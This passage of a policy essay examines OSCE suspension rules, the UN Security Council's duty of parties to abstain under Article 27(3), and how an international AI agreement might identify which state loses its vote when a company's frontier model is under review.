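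The May decision was a separate use of the rule. The Committee acted without Yugoslavia's consent, repeated the test of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" almost word for word, and set an end date that had passed before the suspension began. The admissions fit the rule poorly, because admitting a new state does not respond to a violation, and Belgrade still described the formula as new in May. The rule has therefore been used against one state in one crisis, but in at least three decisions (12 May, 20 May and 8 July).

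### Eight years of an empty chair

The July decision called for a review by 13 October 1992. The Committee extended the suspension in September, November and December, and again in August 1993. Perry lists no later extension, but the suspension continued.

Yugoslavia lost its place at meetings, but its diplomats still received CSCE documents and could circulate their own. The other states still expected it to honour its commitments and pay 0.55 per cent of the budget. It made no payment after 1994, and by August 1998 it owed about 13.3 million Austrian schillings, a little under a million euros.

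Lifting Yugoslavia's suspension proved much harder than imposing it. The July 1992 decision described the terms for lifting it only in general language about complying with CSCE principles and accepting CSCE missions. Every other government had needed to agree to the suspension, but any one of them could keep it in place, because readmission also required consensus. Simic expected Albania and the former Yugoslav republics to have an interest in blocking Yugoslavia's return.

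The two sides also disagreed about what would be enough to end the suspension. In August 1998 the Yugoslav foreign minister called it "baseless and politically motivated" in a letter circulated by the country's UN mission (Jovanović, *Letter dated 26 August 1998 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, 1998). He argued that its grounds had in any case disappeared in 1995, when Yugoslavia signed the Dayton agreement that ended the war in Bosnia. By 1998 the other governments' main concern was Kosovo. They also disputed whether Serbia and Montenegro could claim the old Yugoslav seat at all, since the other successor states had applied as new members. The dispute ended only after Slobodan Milošević fell from power in October 2000. The new government gave up the claim to the old seat, and Yugoslavia joined the OSCE as a new participating state that November.

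Perry, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, set out the argument over Yugoslavia's suspension as it stood in 1998. Supporters held that lifting the suspension without any change in Belgrade's behaviour would signal to all other states that their commitments were optional. They also feared that a Yugoslav delegation would use its restored veto to hamper work in the region. Opponents replied that the one government able to act on the OSCE's condemnations of events in Kosovo was absent when the OSCE issued them. Some preferred to avoid the question because an open debate would probably have shown that the members were divided.

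Perry concluded that the suspension had achieved little beyond a claim to the moral high ground and had not significantly changed Belgrade's conduct. The judgment about conduct seems fair, although UN sanctions and two wars were also affecting Belgrade at the time, and nobody can say how it would have behaved if it had kept its seat.

It is also a hard test for a voting rule. The states had adopted paragraph 16 so that one government could no longer block the rest, and this worked, since the CSCE kept taking decisions about the region throughout. But the May decision had already achieved that with fewer drawbacks. Perry recommended a very similar arrangement for a readmitted Yugoslavia, which would have a seat and a vote on general business, with consensus minus one available for matters concerning the region. The further step in July gained the other states little they could use and gave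 Belgrade a grievance.

### The missions in Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina

Belgrade made use of this grievance in 1993. In August 1992, five weeks after the suspension, the Committee had decided to send long-term missions to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, three regions of Serbia and Montenegro with large minorities. These were the CSCE's first field operations. Czapliński's *The OSCE in the New International Environment in Kosovo* describes their work as promoting dialogue between the authorities and local communities, collecting information on human rights violations and helping to resolve them. The CSCE eventually authorised 40 staff, but according to Czapliński no more than 20 were in place.

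Yugoslavia had no part in the decision to create the missions, but they could not enter the country without its permission. It gave permission in a memorandum of understanding on 28 October 1992. When the memorandum was about to expire, the CSCE asked to extend it. Yugoslavia refused on 28 June 1993, citing its suspension from the CSCE, and the CSCE withdrew the missions in July.

On 9 August, *UN Security Council resolution 855 (1993)* called on Belgrade to reconsider, let the missions resume and accept more monitors. According to the Council's voting record, fourteen members, including Russia, voted in favour and China abstained. The resolution threatened no penalty, and the missions did not return.

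The suspension may be why the CSCE lost its observers. Belgrade presented it that way, and the OSCE's *First CSCE field operations deployed* gives the same explanation, saying that Yugoslavia announced it would co-operate only if it had equal status with the other states. In July 1998, as RFE/RL reported in *Yugoslavia* (1998), Belgrade was still offering to let an OSCE team back into Kosovo only if the OSCE readmitted Yugoslavia at the same time. The OSCE wanted the missions back first.

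But the timing suggests that the suspension was not the only cause. Belgrade had been suspended for more than three months when it let the missions in. Either something else changed between October 1992 and June 1993, or the suspension became harder to bear once it was clear that it would last.

Belgrade was also turning away other outsiders in these months. In May 1993 it refused to accept UN monitors on its border with Bosnia, although it had asked for them, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Yugoslavia Rejects Border Monitors*. President Dobrica Ćosić objected that they would endanger the country's sovereignty and national dignity. That summer Amnesty International feared that Belgrade would also bar the UN's special rapporteur on human rights, and described growing police harassment of ethnic Albanian activists in Kosovo. Human Rights Watch found that the government severely obstructed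 international observers, and that police violence against Albanian civilians escalated in the summer and autumn. A government stepping up repression has a reason to remove observers whether or not it has a seat in Vienna.

Later events support the same conclusion. In October 1998 Milošević agreed to let 2,000 unarmed OSCE verifiers into Kosovo, a hundred times as many as the old missions ever had in place. Yugoslavia was still suspended, and the agreement did not address its status. The threat of NATO air strikes evidently mattered more to Belgrade than equal treatment in the OSCE.

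The suspension therefore probably contributed to the refusal and certainly supplied the justification for it, but the evidence does not show that Belgrade would have let the missions stay if it had kept its seat. It is also hard to say how much harm the withdrawal did. In their final report, the missions said they had helped to maintain relative calm (CSCE, 1993), but they were judging their own work. Foreign embassies filled part of the gap. In November 1993 Baroness Chalker, a British minister, told the House of Lords that British diplomats had visited Kosovo several times since the expulsion and that other CSCE embassies were making regular visits (Hansard, 1993).

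Consensus minus one removed Yugoslavia's veto over decisions, but Yugoslavia controlled access to its territory throughout and could block a decision just as effectively by refusing entry at the border. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on inspectors.

### Russia, Belarus and the missing consensus

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke the commitments on frontiers and the use of force that Moscow had accepted in 1975, and to most OSCE governments it looked like a clear, gross and uncorrected violation. Ukraine called for Russia's exclusion, but the OSCE has not used paragraph 16 against Russia. Doing so would require that none of the other 56 participating states object, and one of them is Belarus, from whose territory Russian troops had advanced on Kyiv.

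Proceeding against Belarus first would not have helped, because Russia would have objected. If the other states had proceeded against both at once, each government could have argued that it was not "the State concerned" in the other's case. Poland and Hungary protected each other in the same way under the EU's Article 7. In October 2020, more than a year before the invasion, Schlager explained that isolating a single country is very hard because most can find at least one ally and usually a few more.

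Votes at the United Nations suggest that Russia had a few more supporters in the OSCE. On 2 March 2022 Belarus was the only other OSCE state to vote against a General Assembly resolution deploring the invasion. Five weeks later, when the Assembly voted to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, four more OSCE states also voted no: Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. So even a rule that excluded both Russia and Belarus might have failed, because some governments that would not defend the invasion were still willing to defend Russia's seat. The suspension passed in the Assembly, by 93 votes to 24, because it needed only two thirds of the votes cast.

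The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, expelled Russia in March 2022. Its ministers can expel a member state by a two-thirds majority. Belarus is not a member.

In 1994, the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly proposed a looser rule called "approximate consensus". Under this rule, Schlager explains, a decision would pass with the agreement of 90 per cent of the members and 90 per cent of the financial contributors. With 57 states, 52 would have to agree, so Russia, Belarus and four Central Asian states could together block a decision. If the test for contributors goes by the amounts they pay, any state that pays more than a tenth of the budget, as the United States does, would also keep a veto of its own. In any case, the states would have to adopt the new rule by consensus, so Russia could block it.

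### Action without a new consensus

OSCE governments have had more success with a procedure that excludes no state. Under the Moscow Mechanism of 1991, a limited number of states can send experts to examine human rights in another state, and in serious cases ten are enough. Schlager argues that this is not really an exception to consensus, because every state consented to such missions when it accepted the Moscow Document.

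In March 2022, 45 states used the mechanism, with Ukraine's support, to investigate violations in the war. That July, 38 states used it to examine repression inside Russia. Russia refused to co-operate, so the rapporteur, the German lawyer Angelika Nussberger, had to work from outside the country. But Russia could not stop the inquiry, and she delivered her report in September. The states could not have obtained even this report under paragraph 16, because Belarus would have objected.

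The OSCE has another exception to its consensus rule, which diplomats call consensus minus two. Ministers agreed on it in Stockholm in December 1992 for disputes between two participating states, so it isn't a way to exclude an accused state and its ally. If the two states in a dispute have failed to settle it within a reasonable time, the Council or the Committee of Senior Officials may direct them to conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and proposes a settlement. Both states may join the discussion about sending them to conciliation, but neither takes part in the decision.

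The two excluded states are thus opponents, such as Russia and Ukraine, and Russia's ally Belarus could still object. Neither side has to accept what the conciliators propose, but the ministers added an exemption anyway. The procedure does not apply if either party decides for itself that the dispute raises issues of territorial integrity, national defence or title to land. A state with no vote on whether to go to conciliation can therefore stop it by calling the matter one of national defence, and a government could readily say that about its most advanced AI models. As far as the public record shows, nobody has ever used the procedure.

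### The case for keeping Russia in

Some governments would not want to exclude Russia even if they could. The OSCE is the only regional security body in which Russia, Ukraine, the United States and nearly all of Europe have seats. It could monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine only if Russia agreed to let the monitors work, and what happened in 1993 suggests that a suspended state may cite its suspension as a reason to refuse. Schlager also mentions a widespread reluctance to give up on keeping all parties at the table.

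She also raises a more practical worry. States would probably keep full consensus for the budget and the admission of members even if they relaxed it elsewhere, so a government that lost its veto on one subject could retaliate by blocking those decisions. Excluding Russia completely would stop it from doing this itself, but its allies could still do it on Russia's behalf.

The case against is that Russia has used its seat to do a lot of damage. It refused to extend the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, which had to close in March 2022 after eight years. It blocked Estonia from chairing the organisation in 2024. The states failed to agree on a budget for any year from 2022 to 2025, mostly because of Russian objections, and the OSCE operated on monthly allotments based on its 2021 budget. The OSCE now funds its main programme in Ukraine with donations, which do not need Russia's consent.

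The May 1992 decision would be the natural model for a compromise in which Russia keeps its seat but loses its say in decisions about Ukraine. But Belarus could block this by objecting, so the other states have had to bargain with Russia instead. In September 2024 all four of the OSCE's most senior posts fell vacant, and they stayed empty until ministers, including Russia's foreign minister, agreed on a package of names in Malta that December. Switzerland holds the chair in 2026, and Russia still has its seat and its power to object.

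## Making a duty to abstain hold: Article 27(3) of the UN Charter

In the UN Security Council, unlike the OSCE, only the five permanent members can block a decision alone. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter (1945), a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. However, the article also provides that in certain decisions "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", even if it is a permanent member.

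Lawyers call this duty obligatory abstention. It applies only if four conditions are all met. *In Hindsight*, a 2014 column by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that monitors the Council, lists them as follows.

- The decision is not procedural. On procedural matters, such as what goes on the agenda, any nine votes are enough and nobody has a veto to give up.
- The decision falls under Chapter VI, which lets the Council investigate disputes and recommend ways to settle them, or under Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional bodies. Coercive measures under Chapter VII are outside the rule.
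- There is a dispute. The Charter also speaks of "situations", and defines neither word.
- A member of the Council is a party to the dispute.

The duty binds elected members too, but it matters much less for them, because an elected member's no vote cannot defeat a draft that has nine votes.

An AI agreement that copied the clause word for word would not reliably stop the accused state from voting. If an American company announced that its model had crossed the threshold and the US government agreed, there would be no dispute, so the United States could vote on whatever followed. An order to stop training would also be a coercive measure like those under Chapter VII, which the clause doesn't cover, so the United States could veto the order even if it had to abstain on the investigation.

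### The compromise at Yalta

The clause dates from the Yalta Conference of February 1945, where the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union settled how the new Council would vote. The American and British governments held that no member should judge its own case, even when the Council was considering force. The Soviet government refused any weakening of the veto. They agreed as a compromise that a party to a dispute would abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but could still veto coercive measures.

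Smaller states attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring, and some objected particularly to a veto over peaceful settlement. The four sponsoring governments, China and the three Yalta powers, replied in a joint statement that France later supported. They argued that the permanent members could not be expected to take on a duty to act in so serious a matter "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts that Tom Connally, a US senator, told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft.

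The argument in the sponsors' 1945 statement is a good reason to let a state refuse to send its own troops, but a much weaker reason to let it stop others from acting against it. In AI, the two cases are nearly the same, because a halt works only if the accused state's own government shuts down the training run. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore reuse the 1945 statement almost unchanged.

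### Who has abstained

The rule came up within weeks of the Council's first meeting. On 4 February 1946, before a planned vote on the presence of British troops in Greece, the Dutch delegate asked whether the parties should take part. The members avoided answering. The sponsors withdrew their drafts, and the President of the Council (a post that rotates monthly) summed up the discussion instead.

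Later that month Syria and Lebanon asked the Council to get British and French troops off their territory. The President ruled that a dispute existed. France and the United Kingdom rejected the ruling but abstained anyway, the first time permanent members had done so as parties to a dispute. France said it had meant to set an example. All three proposals failed. The Soviet Union, which was not a party to the dispute, blocked one of them on 16 February 1946 with the first veto in the Council's history, according to Kleczkowska (2023), in *Judging its own case*.

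The United Kingdom abstained again in 1947, on its complaint that mines in the Corfu Channel had damaged its warships and on Egypt's demand that British troops leave. India and Pakistan were the most consistent, each staying out of every vote on their dispute over Kashmir while it held an elected seat, India in 1950–1951 and Pakistan in 1952–1953. Egypt cited Article 27(3) when it abstained on Palestine in 1950. Argentina cited it in 1960, when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires, but its delegate declined to discuss how the clause applied.

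| Member | Dispute | Years | Votes it stayed out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Troops in Syria and Lebanon | 1946 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Troops in Syria and Lebanon | 1946 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Corfu Channel | 1947 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | Troops in Egypt | 1947 | 11 |
| India | Kashmir | 1950–1951 | 6 |
| Egypt | Palestine | 1950 | 1 |
| Pakistan | Kashmir | 1952 | 1 |
| Argentina | Eichmann | 1960 | 1 |

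Some of these members formally abstained and others took no part in the vote, but both count as compliance. Published totals differ because people count different things. The table has six members, six disputes and 28 votes. Milano (2015), in *Russia's veto in the Security Council*, counts eight cases for 1946–1951, a figure that Security Council Report repeats: four for India, three for the United Kingdom and one for Egypt. That period ends before Pakistan and Argentina abstained, and the count leaves out France. Britain's three cases are presumably its three disputes rather than its sixteen votes. The difference between four and six for India may depend on whether votes to appoint a mediator count.

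Two later cases are doubtful applications of Article 27(3). In 1978 the Council criticised the United States for letting in Ian Smith, the leader of Southern Rhodesia's white-minority government. The American delegate abstained "in the spirit of" Article 27(3), but the resolution arguably concerned a situation rather than a dispute. In 1980 the United Kingdom, which was then administering Southern Rhodesia, took no part in a vote on the territory and did not mention the article.

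If those two don't count, no permanent member has complied since September 1947. The United States and China, the states most likely to be accused over AI, have never clearly complied. As far as the record shows, no permanent member has ever abstained and so let through a decision that it would otherwise have vetoed. In the early cases, the proposals on Syria, Lebanon and Egypt failed for other reasons, and the United Kingdom was the complainant over Corfu.

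### From Mayotte to Ukraine

Milano also counted 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990, a period in which only Pakistan and Argentina clearly complied. The count depends on judging, decades later, which votes fell under Chapter VI and who the parties were, but nobody disputes that failures to abstain were more common than compliance.

France came closest to rejecting the rule openly. In February 1976 it vetoed a draft resolution against its plan to hold a referendum on Mayotte, an island that the newly independent Comoros claimed. Several elected members objected that France was a party to the dispute and should not have voted. The French delegate replied that for years the Council had let the states concerned vote in situations of this sort. The President then said that members must challenge a state's right to vote before the vote, so the veto stood.

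In January 1992, Libya objected before the Council voted on a resolution urging it to meet American, British and French demands over the bombing of two airliners. Libya argued that those three states were parties to the dispute and could not vote, but it had no seat on the Council and no member took up the point. All fifteen members voted in favour, though twelve votes would have been more than enough. The three states ignored the duty to abstain without consequence. Obeying it would not have changed the result, but it would have set a precedent. Two months later the Council imposed sanctions on Libya under Chapter VII, where the duty doesn't apply.

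The vetoes on Ukraine are different, because there the rule could have changed the result.

| Date | What Russia vetoed | Votes in favour | President of the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2014 | Draft declaring the Crimea referendum invalid | 13 | Luxembourg |
| 25 February 2022 | Draft deploring the invasion | 11 | Russia |
| 30 September 2022 | Draft condemning referendums in occupied regions | 10 | France |
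| 24 February 2025 | One of two amendments to a US draft on ending the war | 11 | China |

All four of these had the nine votes they needed and would have passed if Russia had abstained or the President had not counted Russia's vote. The 2025 figure comes from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025).

The 2014 draft fits the four conditions best. It urged the parties to pursue "the peaceful resolution of this dispute" through dialogue, and *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) places that wording squarely within Chapter VI. Even so, no Council member argued that Russia had to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule well, and that the other permanent members may have feared its use against them next. Liechtenstein raised the rule in the General Assembly twelve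 days later, and Australia and Ukraine did so that October.

The February 2022 draft is a harder case. To win votes, its sponsors softened the language and did not mention Chapter VII, which brought the draft closer to Chapter VI, but it still dealt with an invasion in progress. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* noted before the invasion that Ukraine had asked the Council on 31 January to use its Chapter VI powers. If the Council had voted then, while Russian troops were still massing at the border, the case for abstention would have been much clearer. Norway said that Russia should have abstained, but only after the veto. Russia also held the Council presidency that month, so the Russian ambassador would have ruled on any objection raised before the vote.

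The duty to abstain has fallen so far out of use that even critics of Russia's vetoes overlook it. Kleczkowska quotes Article 27(3) in full in a footnote but concludes that Russia is using a privilege the Charter grants without constraints.

### The double veto

In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that a member must abstain only after the Security Council has determined that a dispute exists and that the member is a party to it. The Council therefore has to make this finding about a permanent member while that member can still vote.

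The permanent members secured a further protection in their San Francisco statement. It provided that they must all concur in any decision on whether a question is procedural. This allows the double veto, in which a permanent member first vetoes the proposition that a question is procedural, and then vetoes the question itself. A challenge under Article 27(3) could run like this:

1. Before a vote, an elected member objects that a permanent member is a party to the dispute and must abstain.
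2. The permanent member denies it, so the Council has to decide.
3. The elected member says that this decision is procedural and no veto applies. The permanent member vetoes that claim.
4. The Council votes on whether the permanent member is a party. The permanent member vetoes the finding.
5. The Council votes on the original draft, and the permanent member vetoes that as well.

In practice, the Council never gets past the first step. It has never formally voted on whether a member is a party to a dispute, because the outcome would be obvious. Andreas Zimmermann, a German international lawyer, argues that the double veto cannot extend to this question, since otherwise the duty to abstain would be meaningless for the states it was mainly written for. This reading of the text is persuasive, but it has never been tested, and the permanent members would have to accept it.

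The Security Council's permanent members have little reason to enforce the duty to abstain against one another. Each expects to be a party to a dispute at some point, so each gains from leaving the others' votes unchallenged, even when they are enemies. When Russia brought a biological weapons complaint against the United States in November 2022, both voted on it and neither told the other to abstain. American and Chinese officials could reach the same unspoken understanding about AI.

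The Council's President has occasionally overcome a double veto by treating the question as procedural. This happened in 1950, when the Nationalist Chinese delegate, who then held China's seat, tried to block an invitation to the People's Republic, and in 1959, when the Soviet delegate tried to block a subcommittee on Laos. The Council went ahead both times. The Soviet Union called the Laos decision void, but the subcommittee travelled there anyway.

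The same method might work for obligatory abstention. Under the Council's rules of procedure, a President's ruling stands unless nine members vote to overrule it. If an elected member in the chair ruled that Russia was a party and had to abstain, the ruling would stand if seven members declined to overturn it. This is a reversed vote like the one used for chemical weapons inspections, although nobody designed it for this purpose. The President's ruling of February 1946 on Syria and Lebanon is only a partial precedent, because France and the United Kingdom had already chosen to abstain. Luxembourg could have tried it while in the chair in March 2014, when thirteen members supported the Crimea draft. It would have risked a confrontation with Russia, probably without help from the United States, the United Kingdom or France.

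The drafters of an AI agreement can write the chair's power down in advance, for instance:

*When testing of a model begins, the chair names the accused state in writing. Members have seven days to challenge the ruling. It stands unless two thirds of the members other than the accused state vote to overturn it, and no member may veto that vote. If the chair represents the accused state, the deputy chair makes the ruling.*

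This clause closes the gap that allows a double veto, because the accused state has no vote on whether it is the accused. It also moves the argument over who must abstain to the start of testing, when nobody yet knows what the tests will find. At the UN, members have to object between seeing the final draft and voting on it, which may leave them a few hours, and by then an objection looks like an attempt to rig the result. The clause still depends on a chair who is willing to name the United States or China. The treaty could remove that discretion by having the name follow automatically from a register of developers.

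### Whether disuse has ended the rule

A treaty rule may lapse without a formal amendment if the parties ignore it for long enough and all of them accept this. In 2014, just after the Crimea veto, Security Council Report wrote that obligatory abstentions seemed to have "vanished under a tacit agreement". The last clear abstention had been 54 years earlier, and no member state had raised the issue in the Council since April 2000, apart from one reference to the rule's spirit in 2003.

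Article 27(3) itself provides the best support for this view. It requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which on an ordinary reading means that all five must vote yes. Yet from early on, the Council treated resolutions as validly adopted even when a permanent member voluntarily abstained. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in the Namibia opinion because it was consistent and UN members had generally accepted it. If practice can change the voting requirement in this way, perhaps it can also remove the duty, set out in the same sentence, of a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes.

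Few states protested when the Council passed resolutions despite a permanent member's abstention, but states have kept protesting when parties to a dispute vote. The duty to abstain came up at least ten times in Council meetings before 1991. Libya raised it in 1992 and 1998, and complaints have multiplied since 2014. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, concludes from such objections that no custom or tacit agreement has ended the rule, and that Council members who are parties to a dispute must still abstain.

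Council members who voted in their own disputes usually argued that the matter was only a situation, or that it didn't fall under Chapter VI. These excuses are also evidence that the rule survives, because members wouldn't have needed to argue that it didn't apply if it were no longer in force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice similarly reasoned that a state confirms the rule on the use of force when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception. The main counterexample is France's reply in 1976.

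*Das Veto in eigener Sache*, a German article on Russia's 2022 veto, bases the duty to abstain on the principle of good faith as well as on Article 27(3). This could help in cases that the four conditions don't cover, but a permanent member that ignores the clause is unlikely to follow a vaguer principle.

Kato has the stronger legal argument. The protests were few between 2000 and 2014, and most came from states outside the Council. But ending a Charter rule by agreement requires the consent of the whole membership, and there is no sign of that. The 2024 Pact for the Future, in which UN members called for the clause to be carried out in full, makes it even harder to argue that they have agreed to drop it. This is only mildly encouraging for a drafter, because a rule can remain valid for decades while nobody obeys it.

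### What happens to an unlawful vote

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, wrote in 1950 that if a permanent member votes no when it has to abstain, its vote is illegal and "must not be counted". On this view, the draft resolution passes if it has nine votes in favour and no other permanent member votes against it.

To enforce the duty to abstain, the Security Council would have to announce that a resolution had passed over the negative vote of Russia or the United States. The other permanent members would have to accept this, knowing that their own votes could be next. The League Council did much the same to Turkey over Mosul, but Turkey was not a member of the League, and Britain, the great power in the case, was on the winning side. *Das Veto in eigener Sache* finds a duty to abstain but regards the consequences of breaking it as unclear, and the Charter does not specify them.

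It is also uncertain how much states would gain by enforcing the duty to abstain. Chapter VI resolutions mostly make recommendations. The Crimea draft would have declared a referendum invalid, and the General Assembly adopted a similar resolution twelve days after the veto. Few governments will start a constitutional crisis at the UN over a text they can get elsewhere, which may explain the rule's decay as well as any legal obstacle does. By contrast, a determination that leads to a halt in AI development would be worth a fight, but the accused state would then have far more reason to vote unlawfully and reject the result. The uncounted-vote clause proposed earlier for an AI agreement settles the legal effect of such a vote, but it cannot make the accused state accept the result.

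Kleczkowska considers a different way around the veto. Council members could reject the Russian ambassador's credentials, a procedural decision that can't be vetoed, and pass a resolution before a replacement took the seat. The seat would be empty for about a day, or not at all if Russia's foreign minister flew in to fill it. She also doubts there are proper grounds for rejecting the credentials, and a resolution passed this way wouldn't change anyone's mind.

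### Attempts to revive the duty

Russia's vetoes in 2022 brought the clause back into UN debates. Ecuador and Sierra Leone complained that it was neglected while they were elected members of the Security Council, and Slovenia made the same complaint in the General Assembly. The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted without a vote in September 2024, calls for full implementation of the Charter, including Article 27(3). Russia had proposed an amendment against UN interference in matters of domestic jurisdiction, but the Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it.

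Support for observing the rule comes mainly from states without a veto. Nine speakers at the Council's debate on its working methods on 14 November 2025 called for members to observe it, according to Security Council Report. Luxembourg spoke for the three Benelux countries, and Switzerland for the 27 states of the ACT group, which campaigns for a more accountable Council. None of the fifteen sitting members mentioned the rule, although two of them, Denmark and Slovenia, belong to the ACT group.

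*Living with the Veto* examines several ways to restore the duty to abstain. The Council could adopt a resolution or statement that revives the clause and defines "dispute" and "party to a dispute", as Milano proposed. This would carry the most authority, but the permanent members would have to allow it. The General Assembly, where no veto applies, could define the terms instead. Its definition would have less legal weight, and a vague compromise text might give permanent members new excuses not to abstain.

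The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as *Das Veto in eigener Sache* recommends. The Court could say what qualifies as a dispute, who decides, and whether an unlawful vote counts. Its opinion would not bind the Council, and the states that asked for it could not control the answer. If the judges held that the rule had lapsed, or that the double veto applied to it, the rule's supporters would be worse off.

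An easier step is for a draft's sponsors to state that it falls under Chapter VI. They almost never do, so others have to infer it from the wording. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *The Judge Who Armed the War*, does this for a draft on Sudan that Russia vetoed in November 2024, when fourteen members voted for it. The draft urged and recommended, and avoided the language the Council uses for coercive measures. Bhattacharjee also points out that Russia accused the sponsors of bypassing Sudan's government, an objection that makes sense only under Chapter VI, because the Council can act under Chapter VII without a government's consent. The wording is good evidence that the draft fell under Chapter VI, but Russia's objection is weaker evidence, because governments complain about sovereignty under Chapter VII as well. Whether Russia was a party to the war in Sudan is a separate question.

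Explicitly naming the chapter in each resolution would settle that sort of argument in advance, but sponsors often leave it vague on purpose so that members who disagree about whether a text is coercive can still vote for it. An AI agreement can avoid this trade-off by applying the exclusion to a named decision, such as the determination, instead of to a category that members have to interpret each time.

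The last option is a pledge, open to all 193 UN members, to abstain when the rule applies. Similar pledges exist for vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) reported that 130 member states had signed one of these, the ACT group's code of conduct, by April 2026. France and the United Kingdom were the only permanent members among them, and neither has cast a veto since 1989. The states that use the veto have not signed. A pledge on AI would probably follow the same pattern, with many signatures from countries that have no frontier developers.

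Supporters have since turned to the General Assembly. On 27 March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft resolution that would define "party to a dispute", call on Council members to apply the definition, and invite the Council to report on how it had done so. In June Liechtenstein's ambassador, Wenaweser (2026), told the Assembly of increasing calls for full implementation of the clause. In a Security Council debate on 23 July, Wenaweser (2026) called it a "binding obligation" and warned that a state that appears to judge its own case can damage the chances of a settlement.

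The sponsors have to define the term when every permanent member can already work out which of its own vetoes the definition would cover. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) reports that the sponsors had not submitted the draft for a vote during that session, which ended in September.

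## Naming the excluded state when the developer is a company

The phrase "party to a dispute" assumes that the parties are governments. Its meaning isn't always clear even between governments, as Security Council Report notes, and it suits AI badly. A frontier model belongs to a company, whose home government may have played no part in the training run. If that government accepts the test results, it isn't in dispute with anyone. The company may have chips in one country, researchers in a second and investors in a third, and the governments of all three could lose something from a halt.

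Space law offers a way around the first two problems. Under the Outer Space Treaty (1967), a state is responsible for what its private companies do in space, even if the government did nothing wrong. The Liability Convention (1972) defines a "launching state" as any state that launches an object, arranges for its launch, or provides the territory or facility. One satellite can have several launching states, so a third treaty requires them to agree on which one will register it. An AI agreement could likewise identify the accused state by a factual link to the model, without relying on the idea of a dispute.

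### Five tests for linking a model to a state

The simplest way to link a company to a state is by its place of incorporation, the state under whose law it exists. The International Court of Justice relied on this link in the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970), holding that Belgium could not bring a claim for a company registered in Canada, although most of the shareholders were Belgian. Anyone can look up where a company is registered, but companies can choose the place. Alibaba develops its Qwen models in China, while its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory. Applied literally, this test would exclude Britain instead of China from a vote on Qwen. Using the location of the parent company's head office would exclude China. Companies can move their head offices too, as the Chinese-founded AI company Manus did in 2025 when it moved to Singapore, so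 the treaty should ignore recent moves.

"Place of training" is ambiguous, because engineers in one country can run a job on chips in another. If it means where the staff who design and direct the training are based, it excludes the states with the research talent. Google's main AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, so Britain and the United States would both lose their votes on Google's models. A company can avoid this test by spreading its team across countries or letting people work remotely. The treaty would also need to set a minimum share of the staff, or Portugal would lose its vote if one researcher worked from Lisbon.

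The location of the chips is easier to verify, since a large data centre is hard to hide. A test based on location would exclude the host state, but a developer can rent chips almost anywhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia to use American chips. Under this test Malaysia, not China, would lose its vote on the resulting model. A developer could also split a training run between several countries, so that no single site hosts most of it.

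A test based on state funding or control can be very narrow or very broad. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the United States lacked effective control of the operations concerned. Few private AI developers would count as state-controlled by that standard. A broad test that counted any public investment would exclude too many states. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore, for example, invested in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, but neither runs the company. Governments can get around both versions by investing through private funds or giving instructions informally.

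Deployment, meaning where people can use the model, is the least useful test. ChatGPT is available in more than 150 countries, so nearly every member would lose its vote. A developer could also open its service in a hostile country to disqualify that country from voting. The test can't be applied to a model until the developer releases it, which is too late.

### An American company, a Gulf data centre and a British team

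OpenAI's existing arrangements could make it difficult to name the excluded state. It is a US company headquartered in San Francisco. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. According to EnterpriseAM, the Emirati company G42 is to build the site and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, with support from the US government. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate* reports that G42 is also paying for the buildings. G42's chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of its president.

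In February 2026 OpenAI said it would make London its largest research hub outside the United States. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 30 researchers there and that the team was contributing to GPT-5.2.

Suppose OpenAI trains its next model at the Abu Dhabi site and the London team designs part of the training. This training run is hypothetical, because Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* describes the site as a place for fast inference, which means running finished models.

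| Test | Loses its vote | Keeps its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation or head office | United States | UAE, United Kingdom |
| Where the staff direct the training | United States, and perhaps the United Kingdom | UAE |
| Location of the chips | UAE | United States, United Kingdom |
| Effective state control of the developer | Nobody | All three |
| Any state funding or support | UAE and United States | United Kingdom |
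| Deployment | All three, and almost every other member | Almost nobody |

The chip test would perversely let the United States vote on its own company's model while barring the host state from voting. The effective control test would accomplish nothing, because it leaves all three votes in place.

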